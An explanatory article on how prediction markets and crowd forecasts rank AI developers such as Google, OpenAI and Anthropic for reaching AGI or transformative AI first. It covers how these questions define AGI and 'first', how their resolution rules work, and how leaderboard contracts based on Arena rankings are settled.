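# Which AI developer will reach transformative AI first: how forecasts are combined into rankings and what the rankings mean

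## What does it mean to be first to transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A developer is a company or other body that trains its own leading AI models. Forecasters publish probabilities for which developer will reach transformative AI first. These probabilities come from markets where people trade on the outcome, websites that collect predictions from volunteers, and individual analysts. Combining them gives a ranking of developers.

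Any ranking of developers depends on how forecasters define "transformative AI" and "first" before they consider the evidence. Forecasters differ on both, often without saying which definitions they use.

### Transformative AI and AGI

The definition comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two versions of it. The first, which he offered as a rough sketch, covers AI that sets off a transition at least as momentous as the one that farming or industrialisation brought about. The second is more detailed, and AI meets it by fitting at least one of these descriptions:

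- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as a technology of surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

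Karnofsky noted that neither version strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

Transformative AI is a higher bar than it sounds. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who come across the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. A developer whose product replaced most office software would be very successful commercially but could still fall well short of building transformative AI.

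Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the more inclusive term. A system that analysed the scientific literature, generated hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, but be poor at many things an ordinary office worker does. That system would be transformative without being AGI. An AGI might also exist for some time without changing much, if it cost far more to run than a human workforce. So the first developer to reach AGI might not be the first to reach transformative AI.

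Most forecasting questions nevertheless ask about AGI or something nearer still, largely because someone eventually has to decide the answer. A transition on the scale of the industrial revolution would probably unfold over years or decades, and if several developers were selling similar systems by then, it might be impossible to say whose system had caused it. It is easier to date when a system passes a test of ability. Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a question on a website where people bet play money, requires a system to match human professionals paid up to the median salary for their job, in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses rules taken from Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting. It requires a single unified software system that can, among other things, reliably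 pass for human while exchanging text, images and audio for two hours with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine.

Other questions replace AGI with a nearer or more measurable event, such as a developer's model topping a public ranking next month. Forecasters use these proxy questions as evidence about who will be first. They resolve quickly, but the events they cover are far removed from transformative AI.

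### Prices, crowd forecasts and the rules that settle them

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if Developer A announces AGI before 2030 and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 40% expects an average payout of 40 cents, so they buy, while one who puts it at 20% expects 20 cents and sells. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance. If they balance at 30 cents, observers read the price as a probability of roughly 30%, though fees, small numbers of traders and the cost of tying up money for years can move the price away from what traders believe. The Information describes Kalshi and Polymarket as the two biggest prediction markets. Manifold works similarly but uses play money.

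In a crowd forecast, many people each submit a probability without trading, and the site publishes a summary, often the median. A plain median counts every forecaster equally. Suppose five people give Developer A chances of 10%, 20%, 30%, 35% and 90%. The median is 30%, and it would stay at 30% if the most confident person went from 90% to 99%. On a market, that same person could keep buying and, with enough money, raise the price a lot, because a market price weights opinions by the money behind them.

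Crowds can also forecast quantities. In July 2026, 755 forecasters on Metaculus expected a top score of 96.5 before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles for AI systems, with a range from 94.4 to 98.3. The range and the number of forecasters matter as well as the central figure. Questions about who will be first attract far fewer forecasters.

Both kinds of forecast depend on resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question or contract. A price or median is a probability that the rules will produce a certain answer, which can differ from the probability of the event in the title. For example, one Metaculus question was whether a major developer would claim to have created AGI in 2025. It resolved "No", but a developer could have had AGI without saying so, however unlikely that may be. The question could also have resolved "Yes" because of a false claim.

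### Four meanings of "first"

A developer can be the first to have transformative AI internally, to announce it, to release it, or to get others to recognise it. In the following hypothetical sequence, a different company is first in each sense.

| Invented date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2029 | Staff at Developer A find that a system they have trained matches professionals across most cognitive work. They tell nobody outside the company and set it to work on their own research. |
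| June 2029 | Developer B's chief executive declares that the company has built AGI, and offers no demonstration. |
| September 2029 | Developer C puts on sale a system that does meet the standard. Researchers disagree about whether it does. |
| November 2029 | Developer D releases a rival system after two months of testing by outside examiners, and researchers broadly accept it as AGI. They come round to C's system in January 2030. |

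A had AGI first, B announced it first, C released it first, and D was first to win recognition.

For anyone who cares about what a developer might do with such a system, A's date probably matters most, because A has six months of AGI-assisted research before C's customers see anything. A's date is also the hardest for outsiders to establish, though that could change somewhat. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for external evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies, and that Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. By early December, according to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators. If such evaluators are allowed to speak publicly about what they find, outsiders could recognize AGI sooner after a developer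 has it than they do in the table.

Announcements are easy to date, but a developer could justify one by choosing a low bar for AGI. For example, a Manifold question on whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, will announce AGI before 2027 depends on an official claim by the company, under its own definition. The timing of a release depends on more than ability, since a company may hold back a finished system that is expensive to run or looks dangerous. Recognition may never have a clear date, because researchers who agree that AGI exists may disagree about when it was first achieved.

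Real questions often mix these meanings. In the Manifold question on human-level AGI, the winner is whoever achieves it and is first to reveal it publicly, through a demonstration, a peer-reviewed paper or other verifiable evidence. A widespread consensus among AI researchers overrides this test. C would probably win under those rules because B has shown nothing, though a trader who had bet on D would have a case. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) uses the word "develop" in its title, which on its face points to A.

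Whether a system that never left A's premises would count as transformative also depends on the version of Karnofsky's definition. The rough version requires the system to set off a transition, which this system might not do. Under the detailed version's jobs criterion, the system only has to be able to do the work.

### Leading on a date, and being well placed

Only one developer can reach AGI first, and only once, but some developer is in the lead on every date, including those before AGI exists. Good Judgment Open, another crowd forecasting site, asked whose large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) would rank first on 13 November 2026 in the Text Arena, a public ranking on the website LMArena. Ties are broken by score and then by number of votes, so the question was certain to produce a winner, whatever the state of AI. The answer helps predict who will reach AGI first only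 to the extent that AGI is close or leads tend to last.

Which developer is "leading" also depends on whether unreleased systems count. Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* relied on one person's judgement, based mainly on models that this person could use. By contrast, under the rules of Manifold's *In 2028, will traditional Big Tech be clearly ahead of AI-specific companies*, an advanced system that OpenAI kept in-house would rank above a slightly weaker Google system that had earned $10 billion.

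Being best placed today is an even looser notion. It means having resources that could lead to later success, such as computing power, money and research staff, and no event settles which developer is best placed. One developer might top the rankings in December 2026, another might have the most computing power on order for 2028, and a third might reach AGI before either by finding a better way to train models. International Business Times Australia observed in October 2026 that none of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had defined what winning would mean, and that a benchmark lead, revenue and a product that businesses actually run are separate achievements.

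### The developers on the lists

The same names recur in most questions. As of early December 2026 they are:

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose most capable current model is GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.
- Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which became a listed company on 19 November in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported as a record $81.3 billion share sale.
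- Google, which develops the Gemini models largely through its subsidiary Google DeepMind, and which some questions list under the name of its parent company, Alphabet.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, which has an option of its own in some questions and falls under "another organization" in the Good Judgment Open one.
- xAI, the maker of the Grok models, which merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX early in 2026 and, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported, took the name SpaceXAI in July.
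- Chinese developers, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which questions often group into a single option.
- "Other", which can take in anything from an unknown start-up to a government, depending on what else is on the list.

Each option in a question is supposed to be one entrant, but ownership can make it hard to tell entrants apart. Anthropic is the hardest case. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) valued Google's and Amazon's stakes at more than $100 billion each at the offer price. Neither controls the company. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic and Google are therefore separate entrants, even though Google's shareholders would profit if Anthropic came first.

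Musk may reorganize his companies again. The L.A. Times' *Behind Elon Musk's plans for a mega-merger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026) reported in October that SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla were considering a merger, with AI as the apparent motive. On 3 December Tesla's chair told shareholders that the companies had not reached an agreement, according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026). A merger could matter a good deal to a forecasting question that named only xAI and had no rule for successors, but it would matter little to the Manifold question on human-level AGI, where the option already reads "xAI or another Elon Musk-led AI initiative".

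That Manifold question also combines OpenAI and Microsoft into one option, whereas the question about the end of 2025 listed them separately. Under the rules of the human-level AGI question, a merger or collaboration counts as a win for whichever partner leads the research. If Meta bought Anthropic and Anthropic's researchers still led the work, Anthropic would win. If no partner clearly leads, the option higher on the list wins, and OpenAI/Microsoft is listed first.

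When a forecast groups several developers into one option, such as "a Chinese organization", a 10% chance means the chance that any one of them is first. A typical Chinese developer is therefore less likely to be first than a single American company at 10%.

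## Which developers do direct forecasts favour?

Metaculus and Manifold each have a question on who will build AGI first. Forecasters on Metaculus favour Google's parent, Alphabet, which has had about a third of the probability in every reading in the table since October 2025. Traders on Manifold favoured OpenAI in November 2025, at 29%.

| Question | Reading | Participants | Google/Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | Remaining options |
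|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first AGI | October 2025 | 58 forecasters | 32.7% | 23.2% | 18% | 26.1% across three options |
| Metaculus, first AGI | November 2025 | 61 forecasters | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 26% across three options |
| Metaculus, first AGI | June 2026 | 78 forecasters | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | "Other" 10.5%; two more options 8.4% together |
| Manifold, human-level AGI | April 2025 | 51 traders | 20% | 31% (with Microsoft) | 16% | xAI or another Musk company 12%; another company 10%; a government 9%; Meta 1.2%; a university, non-profit or similar 0.9% |
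| Manifold, human-level AGI | November 2025 | 60 traders | 24% | 29% (with Microsoft) | 12% | xAI or another Musk company 10%; another company 10%; a government 9%; Meta 6%; a university, non-profit or similar 0.7% |

The combined figures for the smaller Metaculus options are 100% minus the total for the other options. The June 2026 reading comes from a list of similar questions beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed*, and may already have been somewhat out of date. By October 2026 the question had 98 forecasters, about a fifth of whom joined after the latest reading in the table.

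### How the forecasts have moved

The biggest change on Metaculus is Anthropic's rise from 18.2% to 26.4% between November 2025 and June 2026, which took it past OpenAI. OpenAI barely moved, and Alphabet lost 1.5 points. Most of Anthropic's gain came from the three smaller options, which together fell from 26% to 18.9%.

Seventeen people joined the question over those months, so the rise could reflect new forecasters as well as existing ones changing their forecasts. If the published figure were a plain average and no existing forecaster had moved, the newcomers would have had to give Anthropic about 56% each to produce the rise. That seems high, so some existing forecasters probably changed their forecasts too. But if the published figure gave more weight to recent forecasts, lower forecasts from the newcomers could have produced the same rise.

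On Manifold, Google's price rose four points between April and November 2025, while OpenAI's fell two and Anthropic's fell four. One trader who bet against OpenAI complained that people favoured it "for no reason at all" when Anthropic was hiring away OpenAI's staff.

The Information reported, apparently in mid-December 2025, that Google DeepMind was the favourite to develop AGI first in two Manifold markets, but it did not name the markets. If the question in the table was one of them, Google must have made up five points on OpenAI within weeks, which is quite possible with 60 traders. If it was not, Manifold's traders may have been favouring different developers on very similar questions at the same time. The same report said Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI in 2026 at 11% to 15%, but announcing AGI is different from building it first.

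### Why the two questions are hard to compare

Metaculus and Manifold offer different lists of options, which affects every percentage. One way to remove that effect is to look only at the cases in which Google, OpenAI or Anthropic comes first, and ask how the probability divides among them. In November 2025 the three had 74% between them on Metaculus and 65% on Manifold. Dividing each developer's figure by the total gives these shares:

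| | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Google/Alphabet | 47% | 37% |
| OpenAI | 29% | 45% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 18% |

The disagreement about OpenAI is still 16 points, so the lists of options do not explain it. Including Microsoft in the OpenAI option might explain a little of it.

The rules for settling the questions could matter more. The Metaculus question stays open until the end of 2075. Voting on the Manifold question closes at the end of 2029, and if nobody has reached human-level AGI by 2030, the winner is whoever has made the most progress towards the criteria. A trader can therefore make money by betting on OpenAI without believing that anyone will build AGI by 2030.

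Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose traders see a 30% chance of human-level AGI before 2030. They think OpenAI has a 45% chance of being first if it arrives, and a 22% chance of having made the most progress if it does not. A fair price for OpenAI is then:

0.30 × 45% + 0.70 × 22% = 13.5% + 15.4% = 28.9%

That is almost exactly the price in November 2025, and more than half of it comes from cases where nobody reaches AGI before the deadline.

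Forecasts of when AGI will arrive suggest that such cases are likely. Manifold traders gave even odds that AGI would come before 2036, according to The Information. Metaculus forecasters expected it sooner. In October 2026, their central estimate for the first general AI system was November 2030, but that is still after the Manifold deadline. Someone would then have to judge which developer had made the most progress. The rules give sample descriptions of what a software developer, a remote scientist and a writer of teaching materials must be able to do, and they exclude any system that consistently makes critical errors a competent professional would avoid. However, they include no method for comparing two systems that both fall short.

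The difference between "develop" in the Metaculus title and "reveal" in Manifold's probably matters less. A separate Metaculus question covers how long the first AGI will have been online before it is publicly announced, as later judged by historians. In October 2025 its 65 forecasters gave a central estimate of 1,334 hours, or about eight weeks, with a range from 11 days to nearly eight months. If that estimate is right, the choice of word would usually change the winner only if a second developer was less than eight weeks behind the first.

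### The favourite will probably not be first

Metaculus forecasters give Alphabet a 33.1% chance of getting there first, which is higher than for any other single developer. But that leaves a 66.9% chance that another developer does, so they think Alphabet probably won't be first.

No developer comes close to a 50% chance of being first in any of the readings. In June 2026, Alphabet and Anthropic together had a 59.5% chance, and adding OpenAI brought the total to 81.1%. Forecasters are thus fairly confident that one of these three companies will be first, but much less sure which one. Alphabet led Anthropic by 6.7 percentage points, less than Anthropic had gained since November.

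An Anthropic or OpenAI win would also not prove that the Metaculus crowd was wrong. Even if forecasters' probabilities were accurate, about two thirds of the favourites they gave a one-in-three chance would lose. The first AGI will arrive only once, so the result will provide little evidence about whether 33.1% was a good estimate.

### Experts have published very few probabilities

No expert panel or survey appears to have published a probability for each developer. The large surveys are mostly about when AI will reach a given capability, rather than which developer will get there first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for example, reports a spring 2026 survey of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). One question was when a model would succeed 80% of the time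 on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037.

The closest thing to an expert forecast of the winner comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the timelines behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, first published in August 2026, looks at six well-funded start-ups founded by prominent researchers. Its main prediction is that OpenAI or Anthropic will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before any of the six has "anything serious". It also says that even Google, Meta and xAI cannot keep up.

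This forecast differs from the Metaculus crowd's mainly over Google, which the crowd considers the most likely winner and the author treats as already falling behind. The two may be closer on OpenAI and Anthropic. The author gives no probability for either company, but as this is the main prediction, the author presumably thinks it more likely than not that one of them will be first. Metaculus forecasters gave the two a combined 48% in June 2026. The author claims to have predicted Anthropic's rise in January 2026, which is some reason to take the forecast seriously, though it is still one person's judgement.

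FutureSearch has also compared developers on factors such as computing power and talent, but those comparisons are not chances of being first.

### How much "other" matters

In June 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave 10.5% to "Other", about half of OpenAI's figure. Manifold's option for another specific company stood at 10% in both readings. A ranking that lists only the famous developers and makes their chances add up to 100% will therefore overstate each developer's chance.

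The six start-ups in the FutureSearch article are natural candidates for "Other". FutureSearch forecast when each would first have a frontier model, usually defined as one that ranks in the top five on a recognised index. A company that keeps its models private can qualify through credible reporting and independent expert assessment.

| Start-up | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
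| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

All six central estimates fall after November 2030, the Metaculus crowd's central estimate for the first general AI system. If these dates are right, another developer would build AGI before the start-ups caught up. The start-ups have a better chance if AGI comes late, and the range around the Metaculus estimate extends to October 2036. They could also reach AGI first in a way that this table would miss. Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs are relying on methods other than large language models, and FutureSearch concedes that its measures might barely register AMI's success.

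"Other" also covers companies that do not exist yet. Discovery Loop, for example, was founded in August 2026, a year after the Metaculus question opened, and the question could stay open for almost 50 more years. The longer AGI takes, the less useful today's list of developers is for predicting who will build it first.

Another Manifold question gives a rough check on how much probability lies outside the leading group. *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling a...* covers companies that charge customers to call their models from software, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples. In April 2026 its 88 traders put the chance at 67%, leaving 33% for other outcomes. On Metaculus two months later, 18.9% lay outside those three companies. The Manifold question closes in 2040, and if it settles as "No" when AGI has not arrived by then, some of the 33% reflects the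 chance that AGI comes later or never.

### Governments

Forecasters think a government is unlikely to build the first AGI, and their forecasts have hardly changed. In October 2024, 90 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) gave a 10% chance that the group would be part of a government project. In October 2026, 97 forecasters gave 11%. Only seven people joined in two years, so the forecast may have stayed stable partly because earlier forecasters never updated theirs. Manifold's government option was at 9% in both readings.

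The chance that a government gets there first may be slightly higher for transformative AI than for AGI, though the difference could easily be noise. In July 2025, Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) had governments at 15% and for-profit groups at 76%, while the separate questions about AGI had them at 11% and 90%. The answers about transformative AI add up to 106%, and scaling them to 100% leaves governments at about 14%, three points above the AGI figure.

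The Metaculus crowd does seem to expect governments to get involved. In October 2026 its central estimate for the launch of a Manhattan or Apollo project toward AGI was February 2028, well before its central date for the first general AI system. If both that estimate and the 11% are right, such a project would probably either reach AGI after the companies do or leave most of the work to them.

Manifold's government option includes government-led research institutions but excludes government-funded work done mainly by a private company. Under those rules, if the United States paid for Anthropic's research and took charge of the resulting system, Anthropic would still be the winner.

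If history is a guide, a government is considerably more likely to control the first AGI than to build it. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined how often the US government controlled major past innovations. It did so for 35% of those developed in wartime or the cold war, compared with 19% in peacetime, and for 38% of those that cost billions of dollars, compared with 24% of cheaper ones. After adjusting for AGI's likely cost and for geopolitical tension, the study gives an illustrative probability of 30% to 31% that the US government will control the first AGI. It describes its estimates as exploratory because the sample is small, and one commenter objected that it applied the concept of government control poorly. Even if the true figure is half as high, it would exceed the 9% to 11% that forecasters give to a government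 building AGI itself.

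## Why do similar questions name different leaders?

Questions about who is ahead in AI have different leaders mainly because they cover different events. Metaculus and Manifold have questions on who will build AGI first. Kalshi and Polymarket also offer contracts on whether companies will claim to have built it, and on whose model will top a public leaderboard on a given day.

The table compares one question of each kind: Manifold's achievement question on human-level AGI, Kalshi's announcement contract on whether any company will announce AGI, and Polymarket's leaderboard contract, *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* Kalshi's rules appear in *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that displays Kalshi's contracts.

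| | Achieving AGI | Announcing AGI | Topping a leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A system matches professionals in at least 95% of remote jobs, and its developer reveals it | A company officially states that it has achieved AGI | A company's model ranks first on Arena's text leaderboard |
| Judge | Researchers, if they widely agree; otherwise whoever settles the question | The company, through its own statement | Arena's users, through their votes |
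| Deadline | End of 2029 | End of 2030, with earlier versions | Noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026 |
| Who can win | Companies, governments, universities and others | Companies only | The company that owns the model |
| If nobody does it | Whoever has made the most progress wins | The contract pays nothing | Some model is always first |

A company can settle the announcement contract without having AGI, and the leaderboard contract will have a winner even if AI stops improving tomorrow.

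### Announcement contracts

Kalshi has one contract on OpenAI announcing AGI and another on any company doing so. The OpenAI prices come from an April 2026 copy of Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, and the any-company prices come from a copy dated June 2026.

| Announcement by | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 | Before 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2026) | 15% | 26% | not shown | 44% | not shown |
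| Any company (June 2026) | not shown | not shown | 64% | 71% | 73% |

These prices limit OpenAI's chance of announcing first but don't determine it. If the prices had been the same in both months, there would be a 27% chance that another company announces AGI before 2030 and OpenAI does not. OpenAI's chance of announcing first would be at most 44%, and probably lower, because the contract also pays if OpenAI announces second.

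Both titles use the word "achieve", but the rules only require an announcement. Solflare's page gives the rule for the OpenAI contract in a single sentence, and Kalshi verifies the outcome from OpenAI. The contract that covers any company is stricter, because the company must say explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" don't count. A private company qualifies only if at least two of the listed business news sources cover its finances or profile. Kalshi doesn't require anyone to test the system, and can verify the announcement from the company, from US securities filings or from 19 news organisations.

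The prices therefore depend on how willing a company is to make the claim, as well as on what its AI can do. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having AGI before 2030 | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of announcing AGI if it has it | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of announcing AGI if it does not | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of an announcement | 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 10% = 22% | 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 30% = 42% |

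B's contract would cost almost twice as much as A's, though A is more likely to have AGI. Changes in price are ambiguous for the same reason. Kubinec reported in *Prediction markets* that the odds of OpenAI announcing AGI by 2030 slowly declined during 2025. Traders may have become less optimistic about OpenAI's research, or they may have decided the company was less likely to use the term.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 came close to testing these rules. Asked about AGI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a press briefing, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. He also thought people might later date the creation of AGI to around this model. But OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim that it had achieved AGI, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate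 as autonomy, cyber skills improve* pointed out. The company's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves its executives a lot of room to decide when they have reached it.

Brockman's remarks probably don't satisfy the contract on any company, which requires an official statement, because he gave a personal opinion. A trader holding the OpenAI contract would have a slightly better case, because its rule does not define an announcement. There seem to be no reports that Kalshi settled either contract after the launch, and it is unclear whether the prices moved.

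### How Arena ranks models

Most leaderboard contracts depend on LMArena, now called Arena. It began as an academic side project at UC Berkeley and later became a company, according to Contrary Research. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the ranking, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026).

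Arena turns the votes into scores with a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model. It resembles the Elo ratings that chess players have, so beating a strong opponent raises a score more than beating a weak one. On the usual chess scale, the chance that voters prefer model i to model j depends only on the gap between their scores, R:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

The method finds the scores that best fit all the votes. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,539, ahead of two other Google models, Argon with 1,528 and Neon with 1,523, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). If Arena's scores follow the chess scale, the 11-point gap between Carbon and Argon means that voters who pick a winner between them choose Carbon about 51.6% of the time. A model can therefore rank first with only a very slight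 advantage over the second.

The contracts also specify a setting called style control. Voters tend to like long answers with headings, lists and bold text. Style control estimates how much these features help a model and removes that advantage from its score. Style control is on by default, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, but the December 2026 contracts on both Kalshi and Polymarket use the ranking with it off. The default table on Arena may therefore show a different leader from the one that will win the contract.

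Polymarket has also offered a version with style control on. In December 2025, Google won both that version and the much larger Polymarket contract that DeFi Rate lists for the month, so the setting probably didn't change the winner that time. It could matter when two companies are close and one company's model writes longer answers.

Even with the same leaderboard setting, contracts can use rankings from different times and have different rules for ties. The table compares Kalshi's terms for named models, Polymarket's terms for companies, and the terms of Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025).

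| | Kalshi | Polymarket | Good Judgment Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of check (Eastern Time) | 10 a.m. | Noon | About 5 p.m. |
| Main ranking | Rank (UB) | Rank | Rank (UB) |
| If tied | Higher score | Higher score, including unrounded values | Higher score |
| If still tied | More votes | Alphabetical order of company names | More votes |
| If still tied | Earlier release | | |

A model's Rank (UB), short for "upper bound", is one plus the number of models that are better than it by a statistically significant margin, so several models can share first place. Polymarket would break a tie on score between Anthropic and Google alphabetically, in Anthropic's favor, but their unrounded scores would have to match, which is very unlikely. The check times could matter more. If a new model took the lead at 11 a.m. on 31 December, Polymarket's contract would have a different winner from Kalshi's.

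### Leaderboard prices in 2026

Traders' favourite for the top of Arena changed from Anthropic to Google between August and October 2026.

| Contract | Reading | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, end of 2026 | Mid-June | 67% | 15% | 11% | 2.5% |
| Polymarket, end of 2026 | 29 July | not shown | 12% | 9% | 3% |
| Kalshi, end of 2026 | 14 August | 66.2% | not reported | 14.5% | 9.4% |
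| Polymarket, end of October | 13 October | 23% | 70% | under 1% | not reported |
| Polymarket, end of November | 24 November | 1.45% | 97.25% | not reported | not reported |

The June prices are from a copy of the same Polymarket question, and the July prices are from Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. Lance! reported the Kalshi prices. The October prices are from 吳 (2026), *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*, when Meta was at 3.5% after releasing its Muse Wonder models. Google won the October contract, ending Anthropic's run of eight monthly wins.

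Polymarket's traders favoured Anthropic in June, at almost the same price as Kalshi's traders did in August. So the difference between Kalshi's August prices and Polymarket's October prices probably has more to do with news between those months, and with the different deadlines, than with disagreement between the exchanges. If Kalshi's prices added up to about 100%, Google's price there was below 10% in August.

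The only clear sign of disagreement between the exchanges is over xAI, which was at 3% on Polymarket in late July and 9.4% on Kalshi two weeks later, though news in between might explain the difference.

The latest available price, 97.25% for Google, is from six days before the deadline, when Google already held the top three places, so the price is weak evidence of who will lead in 2027. DeFi Rate had no December prices from either exchange on 1 December.

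Contracts on models can also give a different impression from contracts on companies. Kalshi's monthly contracts each name one model, while Polymarket's main ones name a company. In three of the 15 months from August 2025 to October 2026, none of the models listed on Kalshi finished first. Anthropic won on Polymarket in two of those months and Google in the third. The prices of all the Claude models on Kalshi therefore don't add up to Anthropic's chance of winning, because an unlisted Claude model could finish first.

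Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?* (2026), one of the exchange's contracts on models, shows the opposite problem. Three Claude entries together had about 99% of the probability, so traders considered Anthropic almost certain to win. The contest looked close only because two of those entries, both settings of Claude Opus 5, were at 53% and 45%.

### Other leaderboards have other leaders

Arena measures which answers people prefer in a chat. In November 2026, measures of other abilities put other companies first:

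| Measure | Leader in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Arena text leaderboard | Google, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,539 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests | Anthropic, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 |
| ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles | OpenAI, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, another combined measure | OpenAI and Anthropic, tied |

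Some of these leads depend on how testers run the models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported Fable's score of 65, but thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* noted that Fable needs its maximum setting to reach it. At the next setting down, the leading models all tie at 62. Astra scored its 100% on a setup that lets it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% on the standard setup, which is designed for comparing companies.

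A contract on one of these measures could easily have a different favourite from one on Arena. Kalshi has a contract on LiveBench, which tests whether models can write and complete code, and traders were offering nearly 60 cents for Anthropic in August. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) compared this with forecasts from eight experts, whose median probabilities were 36.7% for OpenAI and 35% for Anthropic. Seven of the eight thought OpenAI might change the contest by releasing a new model in its Codex line for coding.

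The panel also gave 9.5% to companies without a contract on Kalshi. If one of them wins, all nine contracts pay nothing. Abacus.AI, for example, had no contract in August, when it had the fifth-best model on the leaderboard. If the panel is right, fair prices for the nine contracts would add up to about 90%, and scaling them up to 100% would overstate the chance of each company that has a contract.

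### Deadlines and fallback rules

Changing a deadline rule can greatly alter the probabilities. In June 2026, Polymarket traders gave OpenAI an 11% chance of topping Arena at the end of the year. That month, OpenAI was at 51% in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?*, a copy of another Kalshi contract that pays if a company is first at any time during 2026. Under Kalshi's *TOPAI* terms, the exchange checks the ranking once a day, so a single morning in first place could be enough.

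That contract can resolve yes for several companies, so its prices do not have to add up to 100%. The prices for OpenAI, Meta and xAI alone came to 102%. Google and Anthropic were not in the copy, presumably because both had already been first in 2026. Reading these prices as if only one company could win would give OpenAI a 50% chance, but traders thought it had about a one-in-nine chance of being first at the end of the year.

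A later deadline also leaves more time for the lead to change. In December 2025, Polymarket traders gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance at the end of June, according to Kubinec, but Anthropic won both months.

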